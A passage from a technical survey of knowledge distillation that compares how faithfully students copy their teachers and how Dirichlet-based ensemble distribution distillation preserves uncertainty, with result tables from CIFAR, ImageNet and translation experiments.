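| Teacher's outputs recorded once | 76.45% | 78.11% | 77.56% | 76.95% |
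| Same crop for both | 78.05% | 81.15% | 81.58% | 81.76% |
| Same crop and mixup | 78.00% | 81.54% | 82.18% | 82.31% |

When the student trained on recorded teacher outputs, it eventually overfitted, much as it did with hard labels. When the student and teacher received identical inputs, the student kept improving, and the best one closed about 86% of the gap between a student trained on hard labels and the teacher. Mixup helped only in longer runs, so a short experiment would have wrongly favoured leaving it out.

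Beyer and colleagues also used an ensemble that averaged the scores of two versions of the teacher, which worked at different image resolutions. The ensemble's student reached 82.82%, compared with 82.31% and 82.64% for the students of the individual versions. Most of the benefit therefore came from the large teachers and the long training.

They too found that optimisation was the bottleneck. Adam needed 4,800 epochs to match the accuracy that Shampoo, a more elaborate training algorithm, reached in 1,200. On a set of only 1,020 flower photographs, the student's accuracy rose from 77.5% after 1,000 epochs to 96.9% after a million, close to the teacher's 97.8%.

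Beyer and colleagues measured only accuracy, so their results do not contradict those of Stanton and colleagues. On one set of food photographs, their student scored 87.2% and the teacher 86.2%, so the student cannot have been an exact copy. Stanton and colleagues had also tried identical inputs, mixup and longer training, which improved accuracy but left a large gap in predictions. But Beyer and colleagues' 9,600 epochs on ImageNet involved roughly 50 times as many image views as Stanton and colleagues' 5,000 epochs on CIFAR-100. Nobody has shown whether training on that scale would also bring agreement close to 100%.

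Training the student for longer may help less with language models. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, with enough text, a student with the best choice of teacher did no better than the same model trained without distillation on the same number of tokens, and with other teachers it did worse. This is consistent with distillation helping more when data are scarce.

### Fidelity in language models and other recent work

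Later studies confirm that distillation brings the student closer to its teacher without making it a faithful copy. *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) tested 30 pairs of teacher and student on a particle physics task, identifying which kind of particle produced a spray of debris in a collider. Distillation reduced the divergence from the teacher in every pair, by more than half on average. The students also inherited some of their teachers' mistakes, but distillation removed many more mistakes than it added. Capacity mattered at the extreme, where one student with only a thousand parameters was as far from its teacher with distillation as without it.

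For models that write text, agreement on the final answer is weak evidence that the student reasons as the teacher does. In *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025) distilled language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They measured how often the student gave the teacher's answer and how much the wording of its reasoning overlapped with the teacher's. Neither measure reliably predicted the student's performance. On one set of arithmetic problems, the rank correlation between agreement and performance was −0.63, and on most other tasks it was weak. The comparison pooled students of very different sizes, and the larger ones gained less from distillation, so it could hide a relationship among students of the same size.

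*Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) argues that developers should report the losses that matter for a model's intended use as well as the score it retains. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) gives fairness and social bias as examples of properties that compression can change without affecting standard scores.

Optimisation also limits fidelity in on-policy distillation. *Do As I Do, Not As I Say* (2026) used this method to train a model that answers questions about charts, and the average divergence per token fell only from 0.47 to 0.23. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) examined tokens on which the divergence stayed high. The teacher put most of its probability on one or two candidates for these tokens, while the student spread its probability over many. A training step barely changed this mismatch. The paper attributes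 this to a loss that is nearly flat around such predictions.

The direction of the KL divergence also affects which parts of the teacher's behaviour the student copies. In *ErrOPD* (2026), the teacher was a language model that cut lists short after the seventh item in 2.25% of its samples. Students trained with the ordinary divergence, KL(p ‖ q), made the same error in 99 of 6,400 samples, while those trained with the reverse divergence, KL(q ‖ p), never made it.

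This happens because the two divergences have different gradients. If the teacher gives an option a probability of 0.02 and the student gives it one in a million, the gradient on the student's score for that option is about 0.02 with the ordinary divergence but only 0.00001 with the reverse one. Here the reverse divergence filtered out a mistake. But an answer that only one member of an ensemble favours also has a small probability in the average, so a student trained this way could lose that answer too.

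Speculative decoding is one use of language models in which fidelity has a direct payoff. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and a large model checks them all at once, which is faster than writing them one by one. As *TVP* (2026) explains, the chance that the large model accepts a proposed token is 1 minus the total variation distance between the two distributions:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ_y |p(y) − q(y)|

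If the large model gives three tokens probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and the draft model gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the total variation distance is 0.1 and the acceptance rate is 90%. The distance also predicts top-1 agreement well. In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026), estimates based on it of how often the models' top tokens would differ were off by about 4% on average. Estimates based on KL divergence and calibrated on other text were off by 17% for draft models made from the large model itself and 44% for those made from a different model.

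None of these measures shows whether a student's answers to the same question vary as much as its teacher's. In *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?*, Cui and Pei (2026) trained small students on one sampled answer per question from GPT-2, an early language model. The students' answers varied noticeably less than the teacher's. Cui and Pei attribute this to training on only one of the possible answers to each question. In another of their experiments, however, the students' answers varied slightly more than the teacher's, so the evidence is mixed.

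Small changes to the student's starting weights also reduced its similarity to the teacher, as expected under the optimisation account. Training on three sampled answers per question instead of one raised the match between the student's variability and the teacher's from 0.071 to 0.109, where 1 is a perfect match. A model fine-tuned without distillation scored 0.151.

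## Distilling the spread of predictions into a Dirichlet distribution

A student that outputs one probability distribution per input can copy an ensemble's average prediction, but it can't represent how far the members disagree. Malinin and colleagues introduced ensemble distribution distillation, in which the student outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. From these, one can calculate both the average prediction and the spread around it. The student still runs once per input and has no more outputs than an ordinary classifier.

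### A distribution over probability vectors

Each member's prediction for an input is a probability vector, with one probability per class. A Dirichlet distribution specifies how likely each possible vector is. It has one positive parameter α_y for each class y, and its density at a vector p is

Dir(p | α) = [ Γ(α₀) / Π_y Γ(α_y) ] · Π_y p(y)^(α_y − 1), where α₀ = Σ_y α_y

Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to fractional numbers. The average vector gives class y a probability of α_y / α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the parameters. A larger α₀ means the vectors cluster more tightly around that average.

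With two classes, parameters of (1, 1) make every probability for the first class from 0 to 1 equally likely. Parameters of (10, 10) give the same average of 0.5, but about 95% of samples put that probability between 0.29 and 0.71.

The parameters determine all three uncertainties exactly. Total uncertainty comes from the average vector, as it does for an ensemble, and the formula for data uncertainty is

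data uncertainty = ψ(α₀ + 1) − Σ_y (α_y / α₀) ψ(α_y + 1)

Here ψ is the derivative of ln Γ. Knowledge uncertainty is again the difference between the two.

| Parameters | Average | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 10) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.669 | 0.024 |
| (1, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.135 | 0.558 |

Parameters below 1 concentrate the probability at the extremes. The last row therefore resembles an ensemble whose members each give one class a probability near 1, but not all the same class. A plain student would output (0.5, 0.5) in all three cases.

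### The student and its loss

Malinin and Gales had already introduced networks that output a Dirichlet distribution in 2018, under the name Prior Networks. Such a network produces one raw score z_y per class, as usual, and takes α_y = exp(z_y). Its prediction is then

P(y | x) = α_y / α₀ = exp(z_y) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

This is the ordinary softmax, so the network classifies inputs exactly as a standard one would. The spread is encoded in the overall level of the scores, which does not affect the softmax. For example, scores of (0, 0) give parameters of (1, 1), and scores of (2.3, 2.3) give parameters of about (10, 10).

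The first Prior Networks learned this level from examples that their developers had sorted into familiar and unfamiliar, with a flat Dirichlet as the target for the unfamiliar ones. In distribution distillation, the ensemble supplies the target instead. Malinin and colleagues recorded every member's prediction on each training input and trained the student to make those predictions likely under its Dirichlet. The loss for one input is

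loss = Σ_y ln Γ(α_y) − ln Γ(α₀) − (1/M) Σ_m Σ_y (α_y − 1) ln p_m(y)

The loss uses the average logarithm of the members' predicted probabilities for each class, which changes when the members disagree. In the earlier example of two ensembles with the same average prediction, the average logarithm for each class is −0.69 when both members output (0.5, 0.5) and −2.31 when one outputs (0.99, 0.01) and the other (0.01, 0.99). For the first ensemble, the loss keeps falling as the Dirichlet's parameters grow, so knowledge uncertainty approaches zero. For the second, the loss is lowest at parameters of about (0.24, 0.24), which give a knowledge uncertainty of 0.43. The ensemble's own knowledge uncertainty was 0.64, so the Dirichlet captures the disagreement but understates it in this example.

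The logarithm also makes the loss infinite if a computer rounds one of the members' probabilities to zero. Malinin and colleagues avoided this by mixing 0.01% of a uniform distribution into each prediction.

For networks that predict a number instead of a class, *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) extends the approach by replacing the Dirichlet with a distribution over the mean and precision of a bell curve.

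### Lowering the temperature during training

On the training images, most members put nearly all their probability on one class. An untrained student's Dirichlet is centred near equal class probabilities and gives these predictions almost no density, so the loss is very hard to minimise.

Malinin and colleagues therefore raised the temperature at the start of training. They divided the members' scores by T, which moved the predictions towards the centre, and set the student's parameters to exp(z_y / T). The method did not work well with starting temperatures of 1 or 2. It needed at least 5, and raising the starting temperature from 10 to 20 did not significantly improve the results.

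The temperature then has to be lowered, because softening the predictions also hides most of the disagreement between ensemble members. At a temperature of 10, predictions of (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) become (0.61, 0.39) and (0.39, 0.61), and knowledge uncertainty falls from 0.637 to 0.026. A student trained only at this temperature would learn a distribution in which the members nearly agree. For CIFAR-100, the team held the temperature at 10 for 75 epochs, lowered it steadily to 1 over the next 75, and trained for another 50 at 1.

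### Three spirals

The first test used points on a plane, where one can map a student's uncertainty everywhere. The points formed three spiral arms, one per class, which grew noisier away from the centre. Malinin and colleagues trained an ensemble of 100 small networks on 3,000 points and then distilled it.

An individual network misclassified 13.21% of new points on average, and the ensemble misclassified 12.37%. The plain student kept 98% of that improvement, with an error of 12.39%, and the Dirichlet student kept 88%, with an error of 12.47%. Malinin and colleagues suggest that learning the spread as well as the average takes more of the network's capacity.

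Near the spirals, the Dirichlet student separated the two kinds of uncertainty correctly, with high data uncertainty where the arms overlapped. Farther out, the ensemble's members disagreed strongly, as they should, but the student showed low knowledge uncertainty over large areas, which would wrongly indicate that the members agreed there.

The student failed because the transfer set contained no distant points. The members of an ensemble also disagree less on their training data than on new data, so the student had few examples of disagreement to learn from. The team then sampled a thick ring of points far from the spirals, recorded the ensemble's predictions there and added them to the transfer set. This filled the gaps, and the student's error rose only to 12.50%.

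When the training data lie on a plane, a ring can surround them all. There is no equivalent for photographs, so a developer has to choose some other collection of images and hope that the student's behaviour on them carries over to the inputs it receives later.

### Results on CIFAR-100

Malinin and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks on photographs from CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from LSUN, a collection of scenes such as bedrooms and churches. The figures for the single network and the students are averages of three training runs.

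| Measure | Single network | Ensemble of 100 | Plain student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 30.4% | 26.3% | 28.0% | 27.9% |
| Calibration error | 9.3% | 1.2% | 8.2% | 4.9% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.16 | 0.88 | 1.06 | 1.14 |
| LSUN detection (AUROC), total uncertainty | 75.6% | 82.4% | 73.8% | 80.6% |
| LSUN detection (AUROC), knowledge uncertainty | – | 88.4% | – | 83.8% |

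The plain student kept 59% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy but only 14% of its gain in calibration. It was also 1.8 points worse than a single network at detecting LSUN images, a larger gap than the variation between runs would suggest. It was worse with CIFAR-10 too, scoring 89.0% against the single network's 91.3%, but slightly better with TinyImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, where it scored 68.7% against 67.5%.

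The Dirichlet student was about as accurate as the plain student. It kept 54% of the gain in calibration but only 7% of the gain in negative log-likelihood, compared with 36% for the plain student.

The Dirichlet student's best detection score was 10 points above the plain student's, but only 3.2 of those points came from switching from total uncertainty to knowledge uncertainty, the new measure of disagreement. The Dirichlet student was already 6.8 points ahead when both used total uncertainty. Since total uncertainty depends only on the average prediction, a plain student could in principle have matched the Dirichlet student's 80.6% with that measure.

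Some of the 6.8 points may therefore come from how the students were trained. The plain student trained at a fixed temperature of 2.5, which Malinin and colleagues chose because it gave the best accuracy. They tried gradually lowering the temperature for this student too, but dropped the idea when accuracy fell and did not report the effect on detection. A student trained at 2.5 and run at 1 was not directly trained to match the ensemble's confidence at 1.

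Knowledge uncertainty was also less useful in other settings. For the CIFAR-10 ensemble, it detected LSUN images no better than total uncertainty did (94.4% against 94.5%). With larger networks (Wide ResNet-28-10) on CIFAR-100, it was clearly worse. The ensemble detected TinyImageNet images with an AUROC of 81.8% using knowledge uncertainty and 87.0% using total uncertainty, while a single network reached 83.9%. With VGG-16, knowledge uncertainty had done better than total uncertainty (81.7% against 76.6%). This reversal fits the finding of Christensen and colleagues that disagreement becomes a weaker signal as networks grow larger and more confident.

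Disagreement also did not help to find the models' own mistakes. If a system passes its least certain answers to a person, a good uncertainty score puts the wrong answers first. Malinin and colleagues rated this ordering from 0% for random to 100% for perfect. Using the probability of the top class, the single network scored 72.5%, the ensemble 75.0%, the plain student 73.1% and the Dirichlet student 73.7%. In a related test, knowledge uncertainty did worse than that probability for every model.

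Training an ensemble of 100 networks takes a lot of compute, but 20 networks gave most of the benefit. Students distilled from 20 networks did better than students distilled from five, and using more than 20 brought no conclusive gain. *Self-Distribution Distillation* (2022) trains a network to output a distribution over predictions without a separate ensemble. On CIFAR-100, such networks outperformed standard ones.

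### Auxiliary images

The CIFAR-100 students in the table were trained only on the ensemble's training images. In a second version, Malinin and colleagues added the CIFAR-10 images to the transfer set, with the ensemble's predictions as targets. These images served the same purpose as the ring around the spirals. Training used no LSUN images and did not indicate which images were unfamiliar.

| Measure | Plain student | With CIFAR-10 images | Dirichlet student | With CIFAR-10 images |
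|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 28.0% | 28.2% | 27.9% | 28.0% |
| Calibration error | 8.2% | 1.9% | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| Negative log-likelihood | 1.06 | 0.98 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| LSUN detection, total uncertainty | 73.8% | 80.6% | 80.6% | 83.6% |
| LSUN detection, knowledge uncertainty | – | – | 83.8% | 86.5% |

The Dirichlet student's detection score rose to 86.5%, 1.9 points below the ensemble's. But the plain student improved much more, going from keeping 14% of the gain in calibration to keeping 91%, and became far better calibrated than the Dirichlet student. Its detection score matched that of a Dirichlet student without the extra images when both used total uncertainty. Plain distillation could therefore recover much of what it had lost on CIFAR-100 without changing the student's output.

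This did not happen on the other two data sets. Adding CIFAR-100 images lowered the plain CIFAR-10 student's detection score from 89.0% to 88.6%, still below that of a single network. The Dirichlet student's best score rose from 92.2% to 94.4%, level with the ensemble. Adding CIFAR-10 images changed almost nothing for the TinyImageNet students. Malinin and colleagues do not explain why the extra images helped the plain student on only one of the three data sets.

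The choice of extra images mattered even more for ordinary Prior Networks, which the team trained on the same collections. On CIFAR-10, with CIFAR-100 as the training examples of unfamiliar images, a Prior Network detected LSUN images better than the ensemble did (95.8% against 94.5%). On TinyImageNet, with CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar examples, another Prior Network detected CIFAR-100 images perfectly but reached only 63.7% on LSUN, below a single network's 67.5%. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are very similar sets of small photographs, so this network had probably learned to recognise their style rather than unfamiliarity in general. The Prior Network trained on CIFAR-100 was also poorly calibrated, with an error of 37.9%, which Malinin and colleagues attribute to the flat targets making it underconfident. Copying an ensemble avoids this problem because a member's prediction on a CIFAR-10 image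 can still be confident if the image resembles the member's training images.

### Why the Dirichlet overstates the spread

On familiar images, the CIFAR-10 Dirichlet student's uncertainties were close to the ensemble's, though it gave high values to a few more images. On unfamiliar images, they were consistently too high. Adding auxiliary images raised total and data uncertainty further. The plain students were instead too confident on unfamiliar images, except on CIFAR-100 with auxiliary images.

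Malinin and colleagues give two reasons. The first is the loss, which is equivalent to the ordinary KL divergence from the members' predictions to the student's Dirichlet. It becomes very large if the student assigns almost no density to a vector that some member produced, but only mildly penalizes density on vectors that no member produced. A student that can't fit the members exactly will therefore spread its density to cover all of them.

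The other reason is that a Dirichlet often can't fit the members' predictions exactly. Once its average is fixed, only α₀ controls its spread, so it can't be wide for some classes and narrow for others, or form separate clusters where the members do. Suppose two members output (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). They disagree about the first two classes but agree that the third is very unlikely. Minimising the student's loss for this input gives parameters of about (0.33, 0.33, 0.19).

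| | Average probability of class 3 | Total | Data | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two members | 1% | 0.74 | 0.11 | 0.63 |
| Best-fitting Dirichlet | 23% | 1.07 | 0.50 | 0.57 |

The fit needs a small α₀ to cover the swing between the first two classes. With α₀ this small, the third class's probability can often be 1% or less even though it averages 23%. The Dirichlet therefore gives considerable probability to a class that both members had ruled out. Data uncertainty is much too high and knowledge uncertainty is slightly too low, so total uncertainty is too high.

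Overstating the spread does little harm to detection, since AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If uncertainty rises more on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, the scores of the two groups move further apart. But the predicted probabilities become less accurate, which fits the student's poor log-likelihood on CIFAR-100.

Malinin and colleagues suggested that a mixture of Dirichlets or a logistic-normal distribution could fit the ensemble's predictions more closely. Later work has tried other outputs, such as probability intervals or the latent factors of *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model* (2025).

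### Does plain distillation improve uncertainty?

Two earlier studies had reported better uncertainty estimates from plain distillation. Malinin and colleagues acknowledge the conflict and point to differences in set-up. The studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest.

Englesson and Azizpour (2019), in *Efficient Evaluation-Time Uncertainty Estimation by Improved Distillation*, distilled ensembles of up to 15 ResNets, mostly on CIFAR-10. They used plain distillation at a temperature of 1, without the correct labels. On familiar images, the student's log-likelihood was about as good as the ensemble's. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the student was clearly more confident than the ensemble, which is the same failure Malinin and colleagues found.

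The improvement came from changing the labels. Englesson and Azizpour ran the teacher on each randomly cropped or mirrored version of an image, as Beyer and colleagues later did, instead of reusing the teacher's prediction for the original. Histograms of the student's entropy suggest that its uncertainty on house numbers was then noticeably closer to the ensemble's.

Malinin and colleagues used the older kind of label, so their plain student may have been weaker than it needed to be. But their Dirichlet student was trained on the same kind of label, so the labels alone can't explain the difference between the two. Malinin and colleagues also trained their CIFAR-10 students for 90 epochs, while Englesson and Azizpour trained their CIFAR students for 2,500 and found that the students, unlike their teachers, did not overfit on log-likelihood.

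Even with the longer training, students did worse than the ensemble on familiar images when the task was harder. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's negative log-likelihood was 0.743, compared with 0.819 for a student as deep as the ensemble's members and 0.786 for one 1.5 times as deep. The comparison had no single-network baseline, so it is unknown how much of the ensemble's gain the students kept.

Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tested networks on unfamiliar images that still belonged to one of the classes the network had learned. For example, a network that had learned to tell cats from dogs was shown breeds that were absent from its training data. This is a milder kind of unfamiliarity than showing a bedroom to a CIFAR-100 classifier, which has no correct class for it. They measured calibration and log-likelihood on these images, not how well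 the network could detect that they were unfamiliar.

They distilled ten ResNet-18 networks on four tasks. In one version, the transfer set also included unlabelled images related to the task, about one for every four training images. The table shows how much each method reduced calibration error on the unfamiliar images, relative to a single network. "Adjusted" means they also chose one temperature after training, as Guo and colleagues recommend.

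| Task (unfamiliar images) | Single network's error | Adjusted single network | Adjusted ensemble | Plain student | Student with extra images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (other age groups) | 10.9% | −20% | −29% | −21% | −31% |
| Cat or dog (other breeds) | 7.8% | −23% | −46% | −26% | −31% |
| Type of animal (other species) | 18.7% | −37% | −57% | −45% | −49% |
| Objects (another photo collection) | 1.0% | −2% | −7% | −10% | −7% |

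The plain student was better calibrated than an unadjusted network on every task, which supports the claim that distillation helps. But adjusting the temperature of a single network gave most of that benefit without an ensemble or a student. The adjusted network sometimes did better than the student on log-likelihood. For unfamiliar cats and dogs, it reduced the penalty by 30%, while the plain student reduced it by 22%. On familiar cats and dogs, the student had a 13% higher penalty than the unadjusted network and made 18% more mistakes.

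An earlier version of the study, *G-Distillation* (Li, 2018), presented distillation with extra unlabelled images as a simple solution to overconfident errors. The final version found that neither kind of distillation consistently outperformed the temperature adjustment, and recommended calibrated ensembles to developers who have the resources to run them.

This baseline is also missing from the comparison by Malinin and colleagues. Their Dirichlet student's calibration error on CIFAR-100 was 47% lower than the single network's. In Li and Hoiem's experiments, adjusting the temperature reduced a single network's calibration error on familiar images by 64% to 75%, except on the object task, where the network was already well calibrated. The networks and data differed, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but adjusting the temperature might have improved calibration as much as the Dirichlet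 did, though it could not have improved accuracy.

In a third study, Mariet and colleagues (2020) distilled an ensemble into a BatchEnsemble, a network containing several sub-networks that share most of their weights. According to *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021), each sub-network learned from its own ensemble member. Researchers sometimes cite the study as evidence that distillation preserves uncertainty, but unlike in plain distillation, the student never had to reduce the members to their average, so its results are weak evidence about what averaging loses. Sharing weights also does not preserve disagreement by itself. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) found that a BatchEnsemble trained in the normal way behaved almost exactly like a single network in accuracy, calibration and detection of unfamiliar inputs.

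Whether the spread is worth learning also depends on how the uncertainty will be used. Calibration concerns only the final probabilities, so a perfect copy of the ensemble's average would be as well calibrated as the ensemble. *Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) used plain distillation for language tasks for this reason. Nemani and colleagues compared students with a Dirichlet output and students with an ordinary softmax on four text-classification tasks, and both came close to the teacher in accuracy and calibration or exceeded it. In *Real-Time Uncertainty Estimation in Computer Vision via Uncertainty-Aware Distribution Distillation* (2020), however, students that learned only the teacher's average prediction were worse than the teacher on all measures, while students that learned from its individual samples improved on it by most of them.

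The Dirichlet's advantage in calibration disappeared on damaged images. *Improving Ensemble Distillation With Weight Averaging and Diversifying Perturbation* (2022) distilled ensembles of four Wide ResNets and tested the students on CIFAR photographs with added noise, blur and similar faults. On CIFAR-10, the plain student had an accuracy of 72.5% and a calibration error of 20.2%, while a student with a Dirichlet output had 71.1% and 21.7%. Their calibration errors on CIFAR-100 were close, at 34.1% for the plain student and 35.0% for the Dirichlet student. The Dirichlet student was trained with a revised method from Ryabinin and colleagues, who had found that the original method breaks down when there are many classes.

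## Distribution distillation on ImageNet and machine translation

Malinin and colleagues trained their Dirichlet students on tasks with at most 200 classes. When Ryabinin and colleagues tried the same loss on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, and on a translation model that chooses among 40,000 tokens, training did not converge. They traced the failure to the loss's gradient, then changed both the student's target and the measure of mismatch between the two.

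### How unlikely classes dominate the gradient

For the original Dirichlet loss, the gradient on the student's score for class y is

gradient = α_y · [ ψ(α_y) − ψ(α₀) − (1/M) Σ_m ln p_m(y) ]

In plain distillation at a temperature of 1, the gradient with respect to a class's logit is the student's probability minus the ensemble's average, q(y) − p̄(y), and its magnitude never exceeds 1. The Dirichlet gradient contains the logarithm of each member's probability, whose magnitude grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. If the student's Dirichlet parameter for an irrelevant class is 1, lowering the members' probability for that class from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ changes the Dirichlet gradient by 4.6 and the plain gradient by only about 10⁻⁷.

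With many classes, these contributions add up. Suppose an untrained student's 1,000 parameters all equal 1, and each ensemble member gives the correct class a probability of 0.9999 and splits the rest equally among the other classes. The gradient is −7.5 on the correct class and 8.6 on each of the other 999, so the correct class supplies less than 0.1% of the total. Training then mostly teaches the student exactly how improbable each incorrect class is. Ryabinin and colleagues argue that on complex tasks the student never gets past this stage.

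The gradient imbalance is worse when the student is confidently wrong. If it puts 99.95% of its probability on a wrong class and its Dirichlet parameters sum to 90,000, the gradient on that class is about 1.45 million, compared with −1.5 on the correct class. In plain distillation, both gradients would have a magnitude of about 1.

In a small experiment with spirals, the decline began well before 1,000 classes. With three arms, the error was 1.98% for the original loss and 1.22% for the repaired method described below. With ten arms, the errors were 4.92% and 0.61%, and with twenty, training with the original loss failed to converge. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the original loss because it omitted the gradual lowering of temperature that Malinin and colleagues needed.

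### One target Dirichlet in place of the members

The repair starts by summarising the members' predictions for each input as a single Dirichlet. Its average is the ensemble's average, p̄. Its concentration, β₀, comes from an approximation:

β₀ = (C − 1) / (2D), where D = (1/M) Σ_m KL( p̄ ‖ p_m )

C is the number of classes, and D measures how far the members lie from their average. With 1,000 classes, the concentration is 49,950 when D is 0.01 and 499.5 when D is 1. D is called reverse mutual information because swapping the two distributions in its KL divergence gives knowledge uncertainty, the average of KL(p_m ‖ p̄) over the members. By design, the summary omits finer structure, such as separate clusters of members.

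Next, Ryabinin and colleagues add 1 to every parameter. The target for class y becomes β₀·p̄(y) + 1, and the student's parameter becomes exp(z_y) + 1. This keeps the inputs to ψ and its derivative above 1, since both functions change very steeply below that. Because 1 is added to both the target and the student's parameter, a student that matches the target exactly still has exp(z_y) = β₀·p̄(y), so the softmax of its scores is the ensemble's average.

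However, the addition makes the target understate the strongest disagreements between ensemble members. A Dirichlet whose parameters are all at least 1 has a knowledge uncertainty below 0.43 nats, however many classes there are. Ten members that are each certain of a different class have a knowledge uncertainty of 2.30 nats.

The last change is to minimise the reverse KL divergence, from the student's Dirichlet to the target. Before the added 1, its gradient is

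gradient = α_y · [ (α_y − β_y) ψ′(α_y) − (α₀ − β₀) ψ′(α₀) ]

where β_y is the target's parameter for class y and ψ′ is the derivative of ψ. What counts now is the difference between two parameters. The correct class has by far the largest target, so it has the largest difference, while the target for an irrelevant class is close to zero whether its probability is 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁹.

The table shows the correct class's share of the total gradient for the untrained student described above. The shares come from the gradient formulas, with a target concentration of 100,000.

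| Loss | 1,000 classes | 40,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 50% | 50% |
| Original Dirichlet loss | 0.09% | 0.003% |
| Ordinary KL to the target Dirichlet | 0.007% | 0.000007% |
| Reverse KL to the target Dirichlet | 62% | 57% |

The summary alone would not have helped, since the ordinary divergence makes the imbalance worse.

After dividing by β₀ and dropping a constant, the new loss for one input is

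loss = E[ −Σ_y p̄(y) ln π(y) ] + KL( student ‖ flat Dirichlet ) / β₀

The expectation E is over probability vectors π drawn from the student's Dirichlet. The first term is plain distillation's cross-entropy averaged over those draws, and it is lowest when the draws cluster tightly around p̄. The second term pulls the student towards a flat Dirichlet. The members' disagreement affects the loss only through β₀, which is smaller when they disagree more, making this pull stronger. The loss has about the same scale as plain distillation's, so the same training settings can be used.

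### Accuracy and calibration on ImageNet

Ryabinin and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet and distilled them with both methods. They tested the distilled networks on ordinary photographs and on three sets of altered or unusual images of the same classes: photographs with added noise, blur and similar damage (ImageNet-C), artistic renditions such as paintings (ImageNet-R), and natural photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong (ImageNet-A).

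| Measure | Single network | Ensemble of ten | Plain student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, ordinary photographs | 75.9% | 79.0% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Accuracy, artistic renditions | 35.0% | 38.8% | 36.9% | 37.0% |
| Calibration error, ordinary photographs | 4.8% | 2.3% | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| Calibration error, damaged photographs | 11.3% | 4.5% | 5.9% | 4.5% |
| Calibration error, artistic renditions | 21.3% | 9.8% | 16.1% | 11.8% |
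| Calibration error, misleading photographs | 51.1% | 42.0% | 46.6% | 42.8% |

Some of the students' figures changed by up to 0.3 points in the published version, which does not affect the comparison.

On ordinary photographs, the students kept only 35% and 39% of the ensemble's gain in accuracy, but both were better calibrated than the ensemble. On artistic renditions, both were less well calibrated than the ensemble. The plain student kept 45% of the ensemble's gain in calibration, and the Dirichlet student kept 83%. This gap is about eight times the variation between training runs, so it is not noise. Neither the loss in calibration nor the difference between the students shows up on ordinary photographs.

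Calibration depends only on the averaged prediction, so this advantage must come from how the Dirichlet student was trained. It may not be general, since a Dirichlet student trained with the revised method was slightly worse calibrated than the plain student on corrupted CIFAR images.

### Where the disagreement was lost

To test detection, Ryabinin and colleagues added ImageNet-O, an especially difficult set of photographs from classes not in ImageNet. The table gives the AUROC for distinguishing each collection from ordinary ImageNet photographs. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for total uncertainty and the second for knowledge uncertainty.

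| Unfamiliar images | Single network | Ensemble | Plain student | Dirichlet student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (ImageNet-O) | 50.7% | 54.6% / 61.2% | 48.8% | 52.1% / 53.2% |
| Misleading photographs | 85.8% | 88.8% / 87.2% | 87.2% | 86.8% / 84.7% |
| Damaged photographs | 79.9% | 82.0% / 78.1% | 80.8% | 80.2% / 77.4% |
| Artistic renditions | 83.0% | 86.1% / 84.4% | 83.9% | 83.7% / 81.9% |

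The images in the last three rows still belong to ImageNet classes. On these images, total uncertainty was the better signal for every model that had both signals. The plain student did slightly better than the Dirichlet student, so learning the spread did not help detection.

The ensemble's disagreement helped only on the new classes, and the Dirichlet student lost most of that benefit. The loss could have come from combining the ten predictions into one Dirichlet or from training the student to match it. To find out which, Ryabinin and colleagues also computed the scores directly from the target Dirichlet.

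| Measure of disagreement on ImageNet-O | Ensemble | Target Dirichlet | Student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse mutual information | 62.7% | 62.9% | 53.2% |
| Knowledge uncertainty | 61.2% | 56.2% | 53.2% |

The first row comes from the first version of the paper, which measured knowledge uncertainty by reverse mutual information. By that measure, the summary kept everything, but the student failed to learn it. The match between ensemble and target is expected because the target's concentration is calculated from reverse mutual information. By knowledge uncertainty as defined earlier, the summary had already lost 5 of the 8 points.

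The two rows are compatible because the target's concentration still contains the ensemble's ranking of the images. Reverse mutual information recovers this ranking, while the other formula distorts it. The ranking was therefore available for the student to learn, even if the Dirichlet makes one of the usual measures less useful. The student scores 53.2%, barely above chance, on both.

A likely reason for the failure is that the student was trained only on ImageNet's training images, without the auxiliary inputs that had helped the Dirichlet students of Malinin and colleagues.

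### One Dirichlet per token

When a distribution-distilled model generates text, it outputs a new Dirichlet distribution for each token. During training, the ensemble members and the student all predict the next token from the same preceding text.

Fathullah, Gales and Malinin (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction*, had tried this on sentences by learners of English, using the original loss and an ensemble of five models. On GLEU, a score for corrections where higher is better, single models averaged 69.5, the ensemble scored 70.6 and a plain student scored 69.9. The Dirichlet student scored only 68.0. Fitting a Dirichlet to the members first, then using the ordinary KL divergence, raised its score to 68.8. Training became unstable at temperatures below 3, so they did not lower the temperature further.

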